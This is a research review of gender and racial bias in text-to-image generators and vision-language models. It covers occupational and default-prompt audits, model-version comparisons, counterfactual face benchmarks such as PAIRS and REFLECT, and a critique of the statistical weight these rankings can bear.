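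Adjectives in the prompt could affect the gender of the people drawn more than the choice of model did. FLUX.1-dev drew 17% of surgeons as men for the plain prompt, 5% for a "beautiful portrait" and 67% for a "corporate portrait". In Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding "beautiful" cut the share of paramedics drawn as men from 79% to 21%. In Qwen-Image, it changed the gender split for only one job, lowering the share of men among paramedics from 100% to 67%.

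Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that the word "corporate" in a prompt tends to produce men and "beautiful" tends to produce women. The evidence is strong for "beautiful" but mixed for "corporate". In HiDream, adding "corporate" to the request for a hospital director reduced the share of men from 72% to 25%. Users who add a word about style can therefore unintentionally change the gender of the person in the picture, and they can't always predict in which direction.

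### Race and the language of the prompt

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) looked at race as well as gender in *BAFIS*. They wrote English and German prompts for 151 occupations and used them to generate 21,140 images with five models from around 2024. The table shows the share of faces that the program FairFace labelled White.

| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |
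| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |

Of the five generators, all but DALL-E 3 drew mostly white people for both English and German prompts. For English prompts, FairFace labelled 23% of DALL-E 3's faces Indian, 17% Asian and 16% Black. Some of this variety may come from OpenAI's prompt rewriting. Klassert and colleagues note that the rewriting also turns German prompts into English ones, which would help explain why the language made so little difference.

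The jump in Stable Diffusion 3 is harder to interpret. A prompt in German may work as a clue that the person lives in Germany, which would partly explain why the faces are whiter. But at 97% white, the images show almost no one else, even though a German prompt for an accountant doesn't specify race.

With English prompts, the five models together followed the usual gender pattern. Women made up 14% of faces in construction and maintenance jobs, 26% in technical and engineering jobs, and 72% in healthcare and social services. Individual models differed, and DALL-E 3 drew about equal numbers of women and men overall. Results were more even when the prompt described a job without naming it ("a person who manages finances for others as a profession" instead of "an accountant") or asked for a group of people.

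Klassert and colleagues compared these results with official employment figures for Germany and found no amplification. All the models except Playground v2.5 drew a higher share of women in technical jobs than the German workforce has. That seems to contradict Contreras, but this comparison is much rougher because it uses broad sectors that don't line up well with the 151 occupations. The German prompts also included feminine job titles such as *Buchhalterin* (female accountant), which raise the share of women in any average that includes them. When the prompt used only the standard masculine title, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 drew more than 80% men.

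In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 images with five open models, using ten prompts of the form "A photo of a doctor" and making 100 images for each job and model. Nine people from several racial backgrounds, instead of software, sorted the images into seven racial groups, and the majority vote determined each label.

| Model | Largest group in most jobs | Notable results |
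|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | White, 60–85% | 27% of lawyers were Black |
| SDXL 1.1 | White, 76–95% | Latino people were the main minority, at 10–13% |
| Kandinsky 3.0 | White, 70–90% | 75% of caregivers were Black |
| FLUX.1-dev | White | 100% of chief executives were White |
| Qwen-Image | East Asian, 95–99% | 98% of politicians were White |

Sufian and colleagues write that white men dominate high-status jobs across all the models, but their own results for Qwen-Image contradict this. Its chief executives, doctors and lawyers were nearly all East Asian, though every chief executive was still a man. Alibaba makes Qwen-Image, so the training data may contain far more pictures of Chinese people than Western datasets do. However, the audit didn't examine that data, and the white politicians Qwen-Image drew remain unexplained.

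Qwen-Image also hardly varied the gender of the hospital workers in the audit by Vandewiele and colleagues. In both audits, it seems to draw one kind of person for each job almost every time. This is a separate problem from drawing mostly white people, since a model can avoid the usual Western default and still show users almost no variety.

A larger share of Black people in generated images is not always an improvement. Kandinsky drew Black people in large numbers only for caregiving, which is often poorly paid, and drew mostly white people for the other jobs. Averaging over all ten jobs would make the model look more diverse because of this stereotype.

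### What viewers thought

Klassert and colleagues also asked the public to judge the models. Visitors to a website saw a prompt and up to four pictures from each of two unnamed models. They voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and matching the prompt. They could also declare a tie or reject both models. The researchers converted the votes from 459 comparisons into Elo ratings, a scoring system best known from chess.

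The votes on bias roughly matched the counts. DALL-E 3 came first with 1,082 Elo points, and FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5, the two models that drew the highest share of white people for English prompts, came last with 959 and 953. In the English comparisons, Midjourney finished ahead of DALL-E 3 by 1,030 points to 1,024, which Klassert and colleagues contrast with DALL-E 3's more even statistics. But a six-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 51% of the time, so the voters had practically no preference between the two.

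Four pictures are also a very small sample. A model that draws women half the time will still produce four people of the same gender in one set out of eight, on average. Klassert and colleagues collected no information about who the voters were, and they defined bias in relation to "existing societal expectations", so a voter who expects builders to be men could reasonably have rewarded a model for drawing only men.

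Voters ranked FLUX.1-dev first for image quality and DALL-E 3 last. Someone choosing between the two on image quality alone would have picked the model that drew 87% white faces over the one that drew 43%.

### Prompts with no job at all

Job titles carry stereotypes, so some researchers have left jobs out of their prompts to see whom a model draws by default. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, gave Stable Diffusion 138 prompts for front-facing photos of people, varying the gender and the country or continent. They measured how similar the images were with CLIP and also examined them by eye. The images of "a person" most resembled those of light-skinned men from Western countries, and hardly represented some groups, including nonbinary and Indigenous people.

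CLIP measures similarity rather than counting people, and it has biases of its own. Balestri's 400 images per prompt provide counts for two much newer commercial models. The four prompts mean roughly the same thing in everyday English. The table shows the share of people DeepFace labelled as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
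| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% |

By default, OpenAI's model drew mostly men, while Google's drew 93.7% women. The combined figure for all 3,200 images, 61.5% women, hides this difference.

The reversal between "a human being" and "someone" in GPT Image 1.5 is too large to be chance or labelling error. The wording also seems to have affected Gemini, which drew 54 men for "a human being" and only two for "someone" in the table, though Balestri considers the effect negligible. Ranked by the number of men drawn, the four prompts come in the same order for both models. This could be a coincidence, which would happen one time in 24, or both models could have learned gendered associations that the words have in ordinary writing.

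The two models were much more alike on race. DeepFace labelled 96.9% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 as white, about the same share as for Gemini. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, but labelled 38 people in GPT Image's as Black and six as Asian. The skin tones differed more than the racial labels. Almost none of the people GPT Image drew had one of the three darker skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, whereas about a quarter of Gemini's did for the prompt "an individual".

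Both models also drew mostly young adults, with an average estimated age of 31.7 for GPT Image and 26.5 for Gemini. Children and old people rarely appeared.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected an earlier bias toward men. There is no direct evidence for this, and the results for race count somewhat against it. A company that had adjusted its model to show a wider range of people would presumably have adjusted for race too, but the people Gemini drew were almost all white.

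### Everyday life

Most pictures of people don't show them at work, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts about ordinary life for *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Of the 3,217 prompts, 1,405 were based on activities, such as cooking dinner or mowing the lawn, that American workers had briefly described doing recently. The rest covered 737 places, 500 objects and 575 jobs.

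Five open models, two from the FLUX family and three versions of Stable Diffusion, made 200 images for each prompt. A vision-language model then labelled the gender of each person. The researchers discarded images with no identifiable person and those that showed both men and women, which left about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million images. They tested the labelling model on 229 photographs of real people, and it made one mistake.

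They grouped similar prompts and calculated the share of images that showed women. The table gives some of the groups at either end.

| Prompts | Many women | Few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85% | Football 2%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Baseball grounds 7%, industrial sites 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
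| Jobs | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

Jobs produced the most extreme gender splits, so audits that test only jobs make image generators look more stereotyped than they are across everyday life. The splits for objects were much less extreme, and the share of women peaked at around 40%. Places leaned heavily toward men, and even for schools, the group with the highest share of women, only about two-thirds of the people shown were women.

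The models depicted housework along traditional gender lines. Women appeared in 68% of laundry images and 66% of dishwashing images, but in 15% of lawn-mowing images. Men outnumbered women in activities involving money. Women made up 34% of people in scenes of regular work and 24% in a group of prompts about making money or worrying about it. Their share was somewhat higher in scenes of looking for work, at 46% for job applications and 41% for interviews.

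Some of these differences reflect real habits. Men mow more lawns than women, and Girrbach and colleagues cite research that young men spend more time on video games than young women. But only 9% of the people in gaming scenes were women, and other research they cite finds that gamers are less often male than the stereotype suggests. Most everyday scenes have no reliable statistics for comparison. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate real differences in those scenes too, but say they can show this only for jobs.

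For 365 of the jobs, they could compare the images with the American workforce. In jobs where most workers are men, the models drew an even larger share of men 79% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. In jobs where most workers are women, the two FLUX models exaggerated the female majority 61% and 63% of the time, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Medium did so only 41% and 42% of the time. The models therefore exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones. Contreras's averages show the same imbalance, but here it appears job by job, in different models and with far more images.

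Image generators can also overrepresent women relative to the workforce. About 40% of American dentists are women, yet three of the five models drew mostly women as dentists. Girrbach and colleagues found that every model also drew dental hygienists and assistants, who are mostly women, as women. The models may associate the word "dental" with these more common jobs and therefore draw dentists as women too, though the audit didn't test this.

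The five models tended to draw women in the same jobs. When Girrbach and colleagues ranked the jobs by the share of women in each model's images, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. For activities, they ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. All five models come from two closely related families, so the correlations might be weaker across a wider selection.

Balestri saw large swings between "a human being" and "someone", but when Girrbach and colleagues rotated five openings ("a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague"), none of them shifted the results much across all the prompts. "An individual" did lean slightly toward men and "a person" slightly toward women, which matches the order in Balestri's table. The choice of noun seems to matter most when the prompt contains no other details.

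### How women appear

A model could draw women half the time and still show them in a degrading way. While comparing faces from different countries, Ghosh and Caliskan happened to notice that Stable Diffusion was producing sexualised images of some women, mainly Latin American women but also Egyptian and Indian women.

They checked the impression with a program that rates how sexual an image is. According to the University of Washington, images of a woman from Venezuela scored 0.77, compared with 0.16 for a woman from the United Kingdom and 0.13 for a woman from Japan. These prompts named a gender and a country, so they weren't neutral, but they didn't ask for a sexual image.

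The low score for Japan shows that the model did not sexualise all non-Western women equally. The scores may understate the problem, because the program has previously missed images that people would consider sexual. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter blocked some of the pictures before the researchers could see them, even though the prompts asked only for a front-facing photo.

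## Are newer image generators less biased, and why do audits disagree?

Newer image generators are not reliably less biased than older ones. Some recent models draw more women than earlier versions did, but look no better, or worse, on other measures of bias. Few audits run the same test on successive versions, and audits are hard to compare with each other because they use different prompts, models, benchmarks and labellers.

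### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

In September 2026, Gupta and Brown published one of the few direct comparisons. They gave four versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts for 20 jobs, ten historically done mostly by men and ten mostly by women, and made 2,000 images with each version. The last row of the table covers only five of the jobs.

| Measure | 1.5 (2022) | 2.1 (2022) | XL (2023) | 3 Medium (2024) |
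|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Stereotype score (0 is an even split) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Workforce gap for women, in points | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Variation between prompt wordings, in points | 9.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Share of white people | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Share of men in five selected jobs | 84% | 83% | 85% | 87% |

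Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated the fewest men overall and came closest to matching the American workforce. But the oldest version, 1.5, had the lowest stereotype score by a small margin. Its results also varied least with the wording of the prompt, and it generated the smallest share of white people.

A model can draw more women without becoming less stereotyped. In the ten male-dominated jobs, all four versions drew roughly 94% to 97% men. In the ten female-dominated jobs, the share of men was about 60% for version 1.5 and 45% for 3 Medium. The newest version therefore added women only in jobs that people already associate with women, such as teaching and social work. It also drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

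As a result, the difference between the two types of job grew from about 34 percentage points in version 1.5 to 50 in 3 Medium, closer to the real workforce's difference of about 61 points. This is progress if the goal is for images to match the workforce, but not if the goal is for a job title to reveal less about gender.

The choice of jobs matters too. Gupta and Brown picked five of the 20 jobs (programmer, construction worker, firefighter, cleaner and nurse) for a small comparison with OpenAI's GPT Image 1. In those five, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more men than any other version of Stable Diffusion. GPT Image 1 drew men 70% of the time, but that figure comes from only 20 images per job and one prompt wording.

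Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which is widely used, was the most male-skewed of the four models. Gupta and Brown call this a "deployment gap", because people who stay with SDXL don't benefit from improvements in later versions.

### Did the test treat the later versions fairly?

Gupta and Brown made all their Stable Diffusion images at 512 × 512 pixels, which is too small for SDXL. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a close relative of 3 Medium, at 1024 × 1024. Running a model well below its intended size can produce cropped or distorted people, which might affect both whom it draws and how a program labels them. Gupta and Brown discuss image size only as a problem for their comparison with GPT Image 1.

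The results for nurses are worrying because they differ by more than chance can explain. Gupta and Brown labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. Vandewiele and colleagues, who ran SDXL at 1024 × 1024 and labelled the images by eye, found no men among 500 nurses.

Image size may not be the main cause, because version 1.5 ran at its proper size and 35% of its nurses were still men. Labelling errors could be the cause, because Gupta and Brown set their labelling program, DeepFace, to return a gender even when it could not find a face. They checked 50 labels by hand, but probably only two or three of those were for nurses. Girrbach and colleagues used a different labeller and found that 96% of the people in nursing images were women across five open models, including 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown's figure for 3 Medium is 58%.

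These comparisons suggest that Gupta and Brown counted too many men, at least among nurses. Their ranking of the four versions could still be right if the error was similar for each. If low resolution made SDXL's faces harder to label, part of its apparent bias could come from labeling errors.

Vandewiele and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of full-size models. Across five hospital jobs and all prompt wordings, SDXL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large both drew about 67% men. The comparison covers only one field of work and a different successor to SDXL, but it shows no improvement.

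### A study of 103 models

Vice and colleagues measured a kind of bias unrelated to gender or race in 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They report that general-purpose models have become less biased in this sense over time, while models that hobbyists and others have adapted for art or animation have become more so.

They asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects, three of each. A program captioned the pictures and compared the objects in the caption with those in the prompt. If the prompt asked for an apple and the model drew an apple hanging on a tree, the tree counted against it. The overall score is

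−[ln *D* + ln(1 − *H*) + ln(1 − *M*)]

where *D* is higher when the unrequested objects are spread more evenly, *H* is the average mismatch between the objects requested and those shown, and *M* is the share of images in which a classifier failed to recognise the requested object. Lower scores are better.

General-purpose and photorealistic models both averaged about −1.60, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for animation models. Some of that difference is deliberate. For example, people who use a model adapted to draw Pokémon characters presumably want that specialization, even though the model will do badly when asked for an apple.

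Even on this measure, Stable Diffusion did not improve steadily. Version 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 scored −1.69 and version 3.5 Large scored −1.77, but SDXL, released between the last two, scored −1.45. Vice and colleagues cite versions 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5 as evidence that the model improved with each major upgrade. They classify SDXL as a photorealistic model, so it doesn't count against the trend they report for general-purpose models. SDXL also scored higher than those three versions on their popularity measure, which combines likes and downloads. This fits Gupta and Brown's point about a deployment gap.

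### Newer models and how they depict people

Counts also miss differences in how a model depicts each group. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) prompted generators to show men and women in the same jobs. They produced the requested gender, but tended to show the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2. The main prompts named a person's race or nationality, sex and job, but never mentioned looks. Three programs trained to predict attractiveness scored the faces, and 550 American adults rated a sample. The table shows how much higher each model's faces scored than photographs of real people.

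| Model | Programs (standard deviations) | People (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

The programs' ratings showed Midjourney's faces getting closer to ordinary ones, while human ratings showed the opposite. An audit that relied on the programs alone would therefore have reported an improvement that people didn't see. Alvero and colleagues suggest that the programs may not detect what makes newer generated faces appealing because they learned from photographs of real people, but they did not test this explanation.

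They also compared faces by the race named in the prompt. For all 27 generators, white faces scored higher than Black faces on both of the main automated measures, by an average of 0.61 standard deviations on one and 0.74 on the other. On the same measures, the differences were smaller in photographs of real people, at 0.23 and 0.38, so a constant bias toward white faces in the measures can't explain the whole gap.

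Newer Stable Diffusion models show no sign of narrowing the gap. It was about 0.25 on both measures for version 1.5, but between 0.48 and 0.86 for SDXL, version 3 and version 3.5 Large.

### How the same model can get opposite results

The wording of a prompt can reverse an audit's conclusion about a model. SDXL drew 81% men for the jobs Gupta and Brown tested, but Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* that it drew mostly women when asked for a portrait photograph of "a person". They had set their hypotheses and methods in advance, and had expected more men. The table shows the share of women in 64 images for each combination of model and prompt.

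| Portrait of... | SDXL | Midjourney 6.1 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 87.5% | 84.4% | 48.4% |
| "a warm person" | 81.3% | 87.5% | 45.3% |
| "a competent person" | 0% | 42.2% | 28.1% |

SDXL drew mostly women when prompted with "a person" but only men when prompted with "a competent person". Audits using these two prompts would therefore find opposite gender biases, and both findings would be correct for the prompt used.

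Weinmann and colleagues collected their 1,344 images in two rounds, four weeks apart, in spring 2025. Repeating the test makes it less likely that the results reflect a brief fluctuation, but it doesn't show whether newer versions are less biased, because the team tested the same versions both times.

More than half of the images came from prompts that specified "a man" or "a woman", and these images showed other differences. Women smiled more broadly than men in DALL-E 3's and SDXL's images, while almost nobody smiled in Midjourney's. Men's faces filled more of the picture than women's in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, but not in SDXL. Which model looks fairest therefore depends on both the prompt and the feature measured.

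*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models using places, jobs and surnames as clues to race, and compared the images with population data for each one. The results varied with the type of clue as well as the model. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most.

Audits can also seem to disagree because different models have similar names. Men made up about 24% of the people FLUX.1-dev drew in Vandewiele and colleagues' audit of hospital jobs, but 69.3% of those FLUX1.1 [pro] drew in Contreras's audit of 75 jobs. These are different models from the same company. The audits also covered different jobs and used different prompts, with Vandewiele and colleagues asking for portraits and Contreras asking for people actively doing their work.

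The choice of hospital jobs probably isn't the whole explanation. When Klassert and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev on 151 occupations, it drew more women than men or nearly equal numbers, depending on the language of the prompt. This makes it more likely that the two FLUX models really differ, but confirming that would require giving both the same prompts.

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew about equal numbers of women and men in Klassert and colleagues' audit, while two-thirds of the people drawn by the newer GPT Image 1 in Contreras's audit were men. OpenAI's models may have become more biased, but the two audits also used different jobs, prompts and labellers.

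### How much can a ranking show?

Even when every model gets the same prompts, small samples can make a ranking look more precise than it is. Contreras made one image per prompt, or 75 for most models, so a single image changes a model's share of men by 1.3 percentage points. GPT Image 1 drew 66.7% men and Imagen 4 drew 52.0%, a difference of 14.7 points. If each image is an independent draw, the 95% margin of error for that difference is

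1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333/75 + 0.520 × 0.480/75) ≈ 0.155, or 15.5 points.

The true difference could then be anywhere from about −1 to 30 points, so the two models might draw men equally often.

This calculation is too cautious because it treats the mix of jobs as random, although both models got the same jobs. Both models drew men in 96% of images for stereotypically male jobs and 16% for stereotypically female jobs. The entire difference comes from the 25 jobs with no strong stereotype, where GPT Image 1 drew 22 men and Imagen 4 drew 11. Accounting for the three job types reduces the margin of error to about 11 points, which makes the difference look real.

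But a ranking of 13 models contains 78 possible pairs, and some will differ by chance. A strict correction for testing every pair widens the margin for these two models to about 19 points, so their order is again uncertain. Only five images separate the seven models with the highest shares of men, so their order means very little. The difference between the highest share, 73.3% for Recraft V3, and the lowest, 46.7% for Gen-4, remains significant after the correction.

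The choice of score can also change the ranking. Contreras calculated how much further each model's images were from an even gender split than the American workforce, using only the male-typed and female-typed jobs. Gen-4, with its sharp contrast between the two, had the worst result of the 13 models, exaggerating the imbalance by 44%. GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 tied at 26% because this score excludes the only jobs in which they differed.

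## How do models judge the people they see in photographs?

Vision-language models often answer differently about people who differ only in perceived gender or race. In one 2026 test, they mostly picked men over women as the higher earner, and women over men as the stranger they would rather approach. The effect was strong when a model chose between two faces, but much less consistent when it also had a short biography.

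### Who is just "a person"?

Some of the early evidence comes from CLIP, which matches images with captions. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP treats some groups as the default. Linguists call a word "marked" when it adds something to the ordinary form, as "lioness" does to "lion".

One study tested CLIP on FairFace, a dataset of faces that crowdworkers had labelled by perceived race, gender and age. It checked whether CLIP rated "a photo of a person" as a better match for each face than any of seven captions that named a race. The "person" caption was the best match for 47.9% of white people, but for less than 17% of every other group, and for less than 1.5% of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. In a similar test with gender captions, it was the best match for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

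*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared the captions in pairs. In three sets of faces, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white people. Random choice would give 50%, so CLIP did not consistently favor the caption that left out their race. But for Black and Asian people, it tended to score the caption that named their race higher.

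### Why ordinary photographs can mislead

Suppose a model guesses lower salaries for the women than for the men in photographs from the web. It may be responding to their faces or, if more of the men are wearing suits, to the suits. Gender and race vary together with clothing, setting, pose and image quality, so simply comparing the guesses for each group can't separate their effects.

Visual details in a photograph affect how models judge the people in it. *Bias in the Picture*, a benchmark of 1,343 questions about news images, found that visual context systematically shifts models' answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) links even the colour pink to a model's internal associations with women.

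Counterfactual images are meant to solve this problem. If only the person differs, the clothes and the setting can't explain a difference in the answers.

### The same scene with a different person

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used Midjourney to make PAIRS, a set of counterfactual images. It has 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Most of the scenes can be read in two ways. For example, someone in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and someone opening a window could be a homeowner or a burglar.

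In one study, researchers asked four open models to choose between two jobs for the person in each of 20 workplace scenes. Choosing the job that mostly men do scored 1, choosing the job that mostly women do scored −1, and a refusal or any other answer scored 0. An unbiased model could refuse to choose or rely on other clues in the picture, but either way its average score should be the same for men and women. All four models scored significantly higher for men. They tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses, and to label a man with a headset as a systems administrator but a woman with one as a receptionist.

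The results for race were more mixed. Three of the four models rated white people as having higher social status, and the difference was significant for two of them. When asked whether the person was a criminal or doing something innocent, no model treated Black and white people significantly differently. That test had only ten scenes, so it could have missed a moderate bias. An earlier study, *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), found that CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of images of men and 9.8% of images of women.

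Bias also appeared when the models wrote freely about the same ten scenes. One scene showed a person in an orange prison jumpsuit. All four models used words related to crime or prison for the Black man, three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. As with CLIP, the models often called Black people "Black" or "African-American" but did not call white people "white".

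It is harder to say what an unbiased story would look like. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that ignoring race can mean ignoring discrimination, so a story about a Black character might reasonably mention it. But the models often gave Black characters a childhood of poverty to overcome, which repeats a stereotype. Fraser and Kiritchenko conclude that the right answer depends on what the story is for.

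### Scaling up

Making PAIRS took a lot of manual work. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process with Stable Diffusion in *SocialCounterfactuals*. As Stable Diffusion makes a picture, it computes which parts of the image each word of the prompt affects. Their method reuses much of this information from one picture to the next, so changing "Asian female doctor" to "Black male doctor" leaves most of the scene unchanged. They generated about 5.4 million images and kept 170,832 after removing poor ones with CLIP and other filters. In a sample they checked by hand, 97.5% of the images matched their captions.

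They used the images to test six CLIP-type models. For each job, the model retrieved the 12 images that best matched a neutral prompt such as "a construction worker", from a pool with equal numbers of images for each of 12 combinations of race and gender. The score is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share of the results divided by its fair share, 1/12. If that group is white men, for example, and they appear in three of the 12 images, the score is ln(3/12 ÷ 1/12) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

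All six models had skewed results, but this score is hard to interpret without a comparison with chance. If each search returned 12 images picked at random, at least one group would appear three or more times in about two-thirds of searches.

For *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), Howard, Fraser and colleagues collected over 57 million answers about the same images from five open chat models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a program to rate each answer's toxicity, then compared the most and least toxic answers within each set of matched images. The differences were usually small. But in the sets where the five open models' answers differed most, the most toxic answer was about a Black man or a Black woman 40–50% of the time. Those are two of the 12 combinations of race and gender, so without bias the figure would be about 17%. A product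 with many users could therefore produce many offensive answers even if a typical answer is harmless.

### Changing only the face

PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals contain only generated pictures, which may differ from real photographs in ways that affect a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started from real photographs and changed only the faces.

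The FOCUS dataset has 480 images, made from eight photographs for each of six jobs: chief executive, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image edited each photograph into ten versions, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of the images it checked and the intended gender in all of them.

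The REFLECT benchmark uses FOCUS in three tasks. In the first, a model sees two versions of the same photograph and picks one. In the second, it sees a single version and chooses a salary bracket or education level. In the third, it recommends a salary after seeing a portrait and reading a biography. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B.

#### Choosing between two faces

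The questions in the first task were who seemed to earn more, who seemed more educated, and whom the user would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Ten versions of a photograph make 45 possible pairs. The researchers showed each pair twice, in both orders, and kept the result only if the model chose the same person both times. They then calculated a win rate for each group:

Win rate = comparisons where the model chose the group ÷ comparisons that included the group

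In a made-up example using the eight photographs of chief executives, the Black woman appears in nine pairs per photograph, or 72 in total. If the researchers discard 12 of these and the model chooses her in six of the remaining 60, her win rate is 10%. If the model had no preference, it would be about 50%.

The formula can mislead when applied to broader groups, such as men. A comparison between two men counts as a win for men whichever one the model picks, so men would win 64% of the time across all the pairs even if the model had no preference. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the effect of gender by comparing men and women of the same race.

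The models favoured men on income and women on perceived safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to favour men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed. On income, white men often did best and Black women often did worst, with win rates near zero against many other groups.

The table shows how one-sided the choices were. Each figure is the win rate of the group the model preferred in a pair of groups, such as Asian men and Latino women, averaged over all 45 pairs.

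| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

Chance alone would produce about 56%, because each figure combines small sets of at most 48 comparisons. The results are far above that, especially for income. The models also largely agreed about which groups looked richer (correlations between 0.71 and 0.91), but agreed less about education and safety.

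#### Judging one face at a time

When shown one photograph at a time and asked to choose a salary bracket, the models again placed men higher than women on average, and most other racial groups lower than white people. On education, Qwen favoured men, while Llama and GPT-5 favoured women, although GPT-5 had leaned toward men when it compared two people.

These averages are less certain than the results for pairs. Chen and colleagues recalculated the averages many times, using random selections of the original photographs, to see how much they depended on which photographs were chosen. The gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four. The reversal in GPT-5's results could therefore be noise.

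They put more weight on a measure of how far one group's whole spread of answers differs from everyone's, which was clearly above zero in all eight combinations. But this measure cannot be negative, and random variation pushes it above zero even without bias, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

#### Recommending a salary

The third task is closest to a real decision. Each model acted as a hiring manager. It received a job title, a biography and a portrait, and had to reply with an annual salary in dollars. The researchers combined 50 biographies with all 80 portraits for each of six jobs, which gave 24,000 cases per model. They reported results for three models. The table shows the number of jobs in which the person's race or gender had a statistically significant effect on the salary.

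| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 jobs | 1 of 6 jobs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 jobs | 2 of 6 jobs |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 jobs | 0 of 6 jobs |

Llama's recommendations clearly depended on race. GPT-5's only significant result was for doctors (p = 0.039), and 12 tests would produce at least one false positive nearly half the time. The results therefore give little evidence that GPT-5 adjusts salaries by race or gender when given a biography, even though it almost always picked the same groups as richer in the first task.

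The direction of the effects also changed with the job and the model. Chen and colleagues report the largest racial gaps for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who weren't white, though the effect was statistically significant only for Llama. They note that a few extremely high salaries can distort the averages and make real differences harder to detect.

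A photograph of a person may bias a model's judgement less than a written statement of the person's race. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, gave four open models a speaker's race and gender either in text or in an image, and asked how polite or offensive a remark was. Naming the speaker's race in the text sharply increased bias. Models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person.

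### How much do these tests prove?

Comparisons between two faces exaggerate the size of the bias because the model has to pick one. A slight but consistent preference for the man can make it pick him nearly every time, so a 93% win rate doesn't mean that the model predicts a large difference in income.

The prompt is a bigger problem. The models had to estimate "how people in society might intuitively judge others based on appearance", even if the answer reflected a stereotype. A person who rejected those stereotypes could truthfully give the same answers, so the first task partly measures whether a model can report stereotypes rather than whether it applies them. The other two tasks didn't include this instruction, and their results were less consistent.

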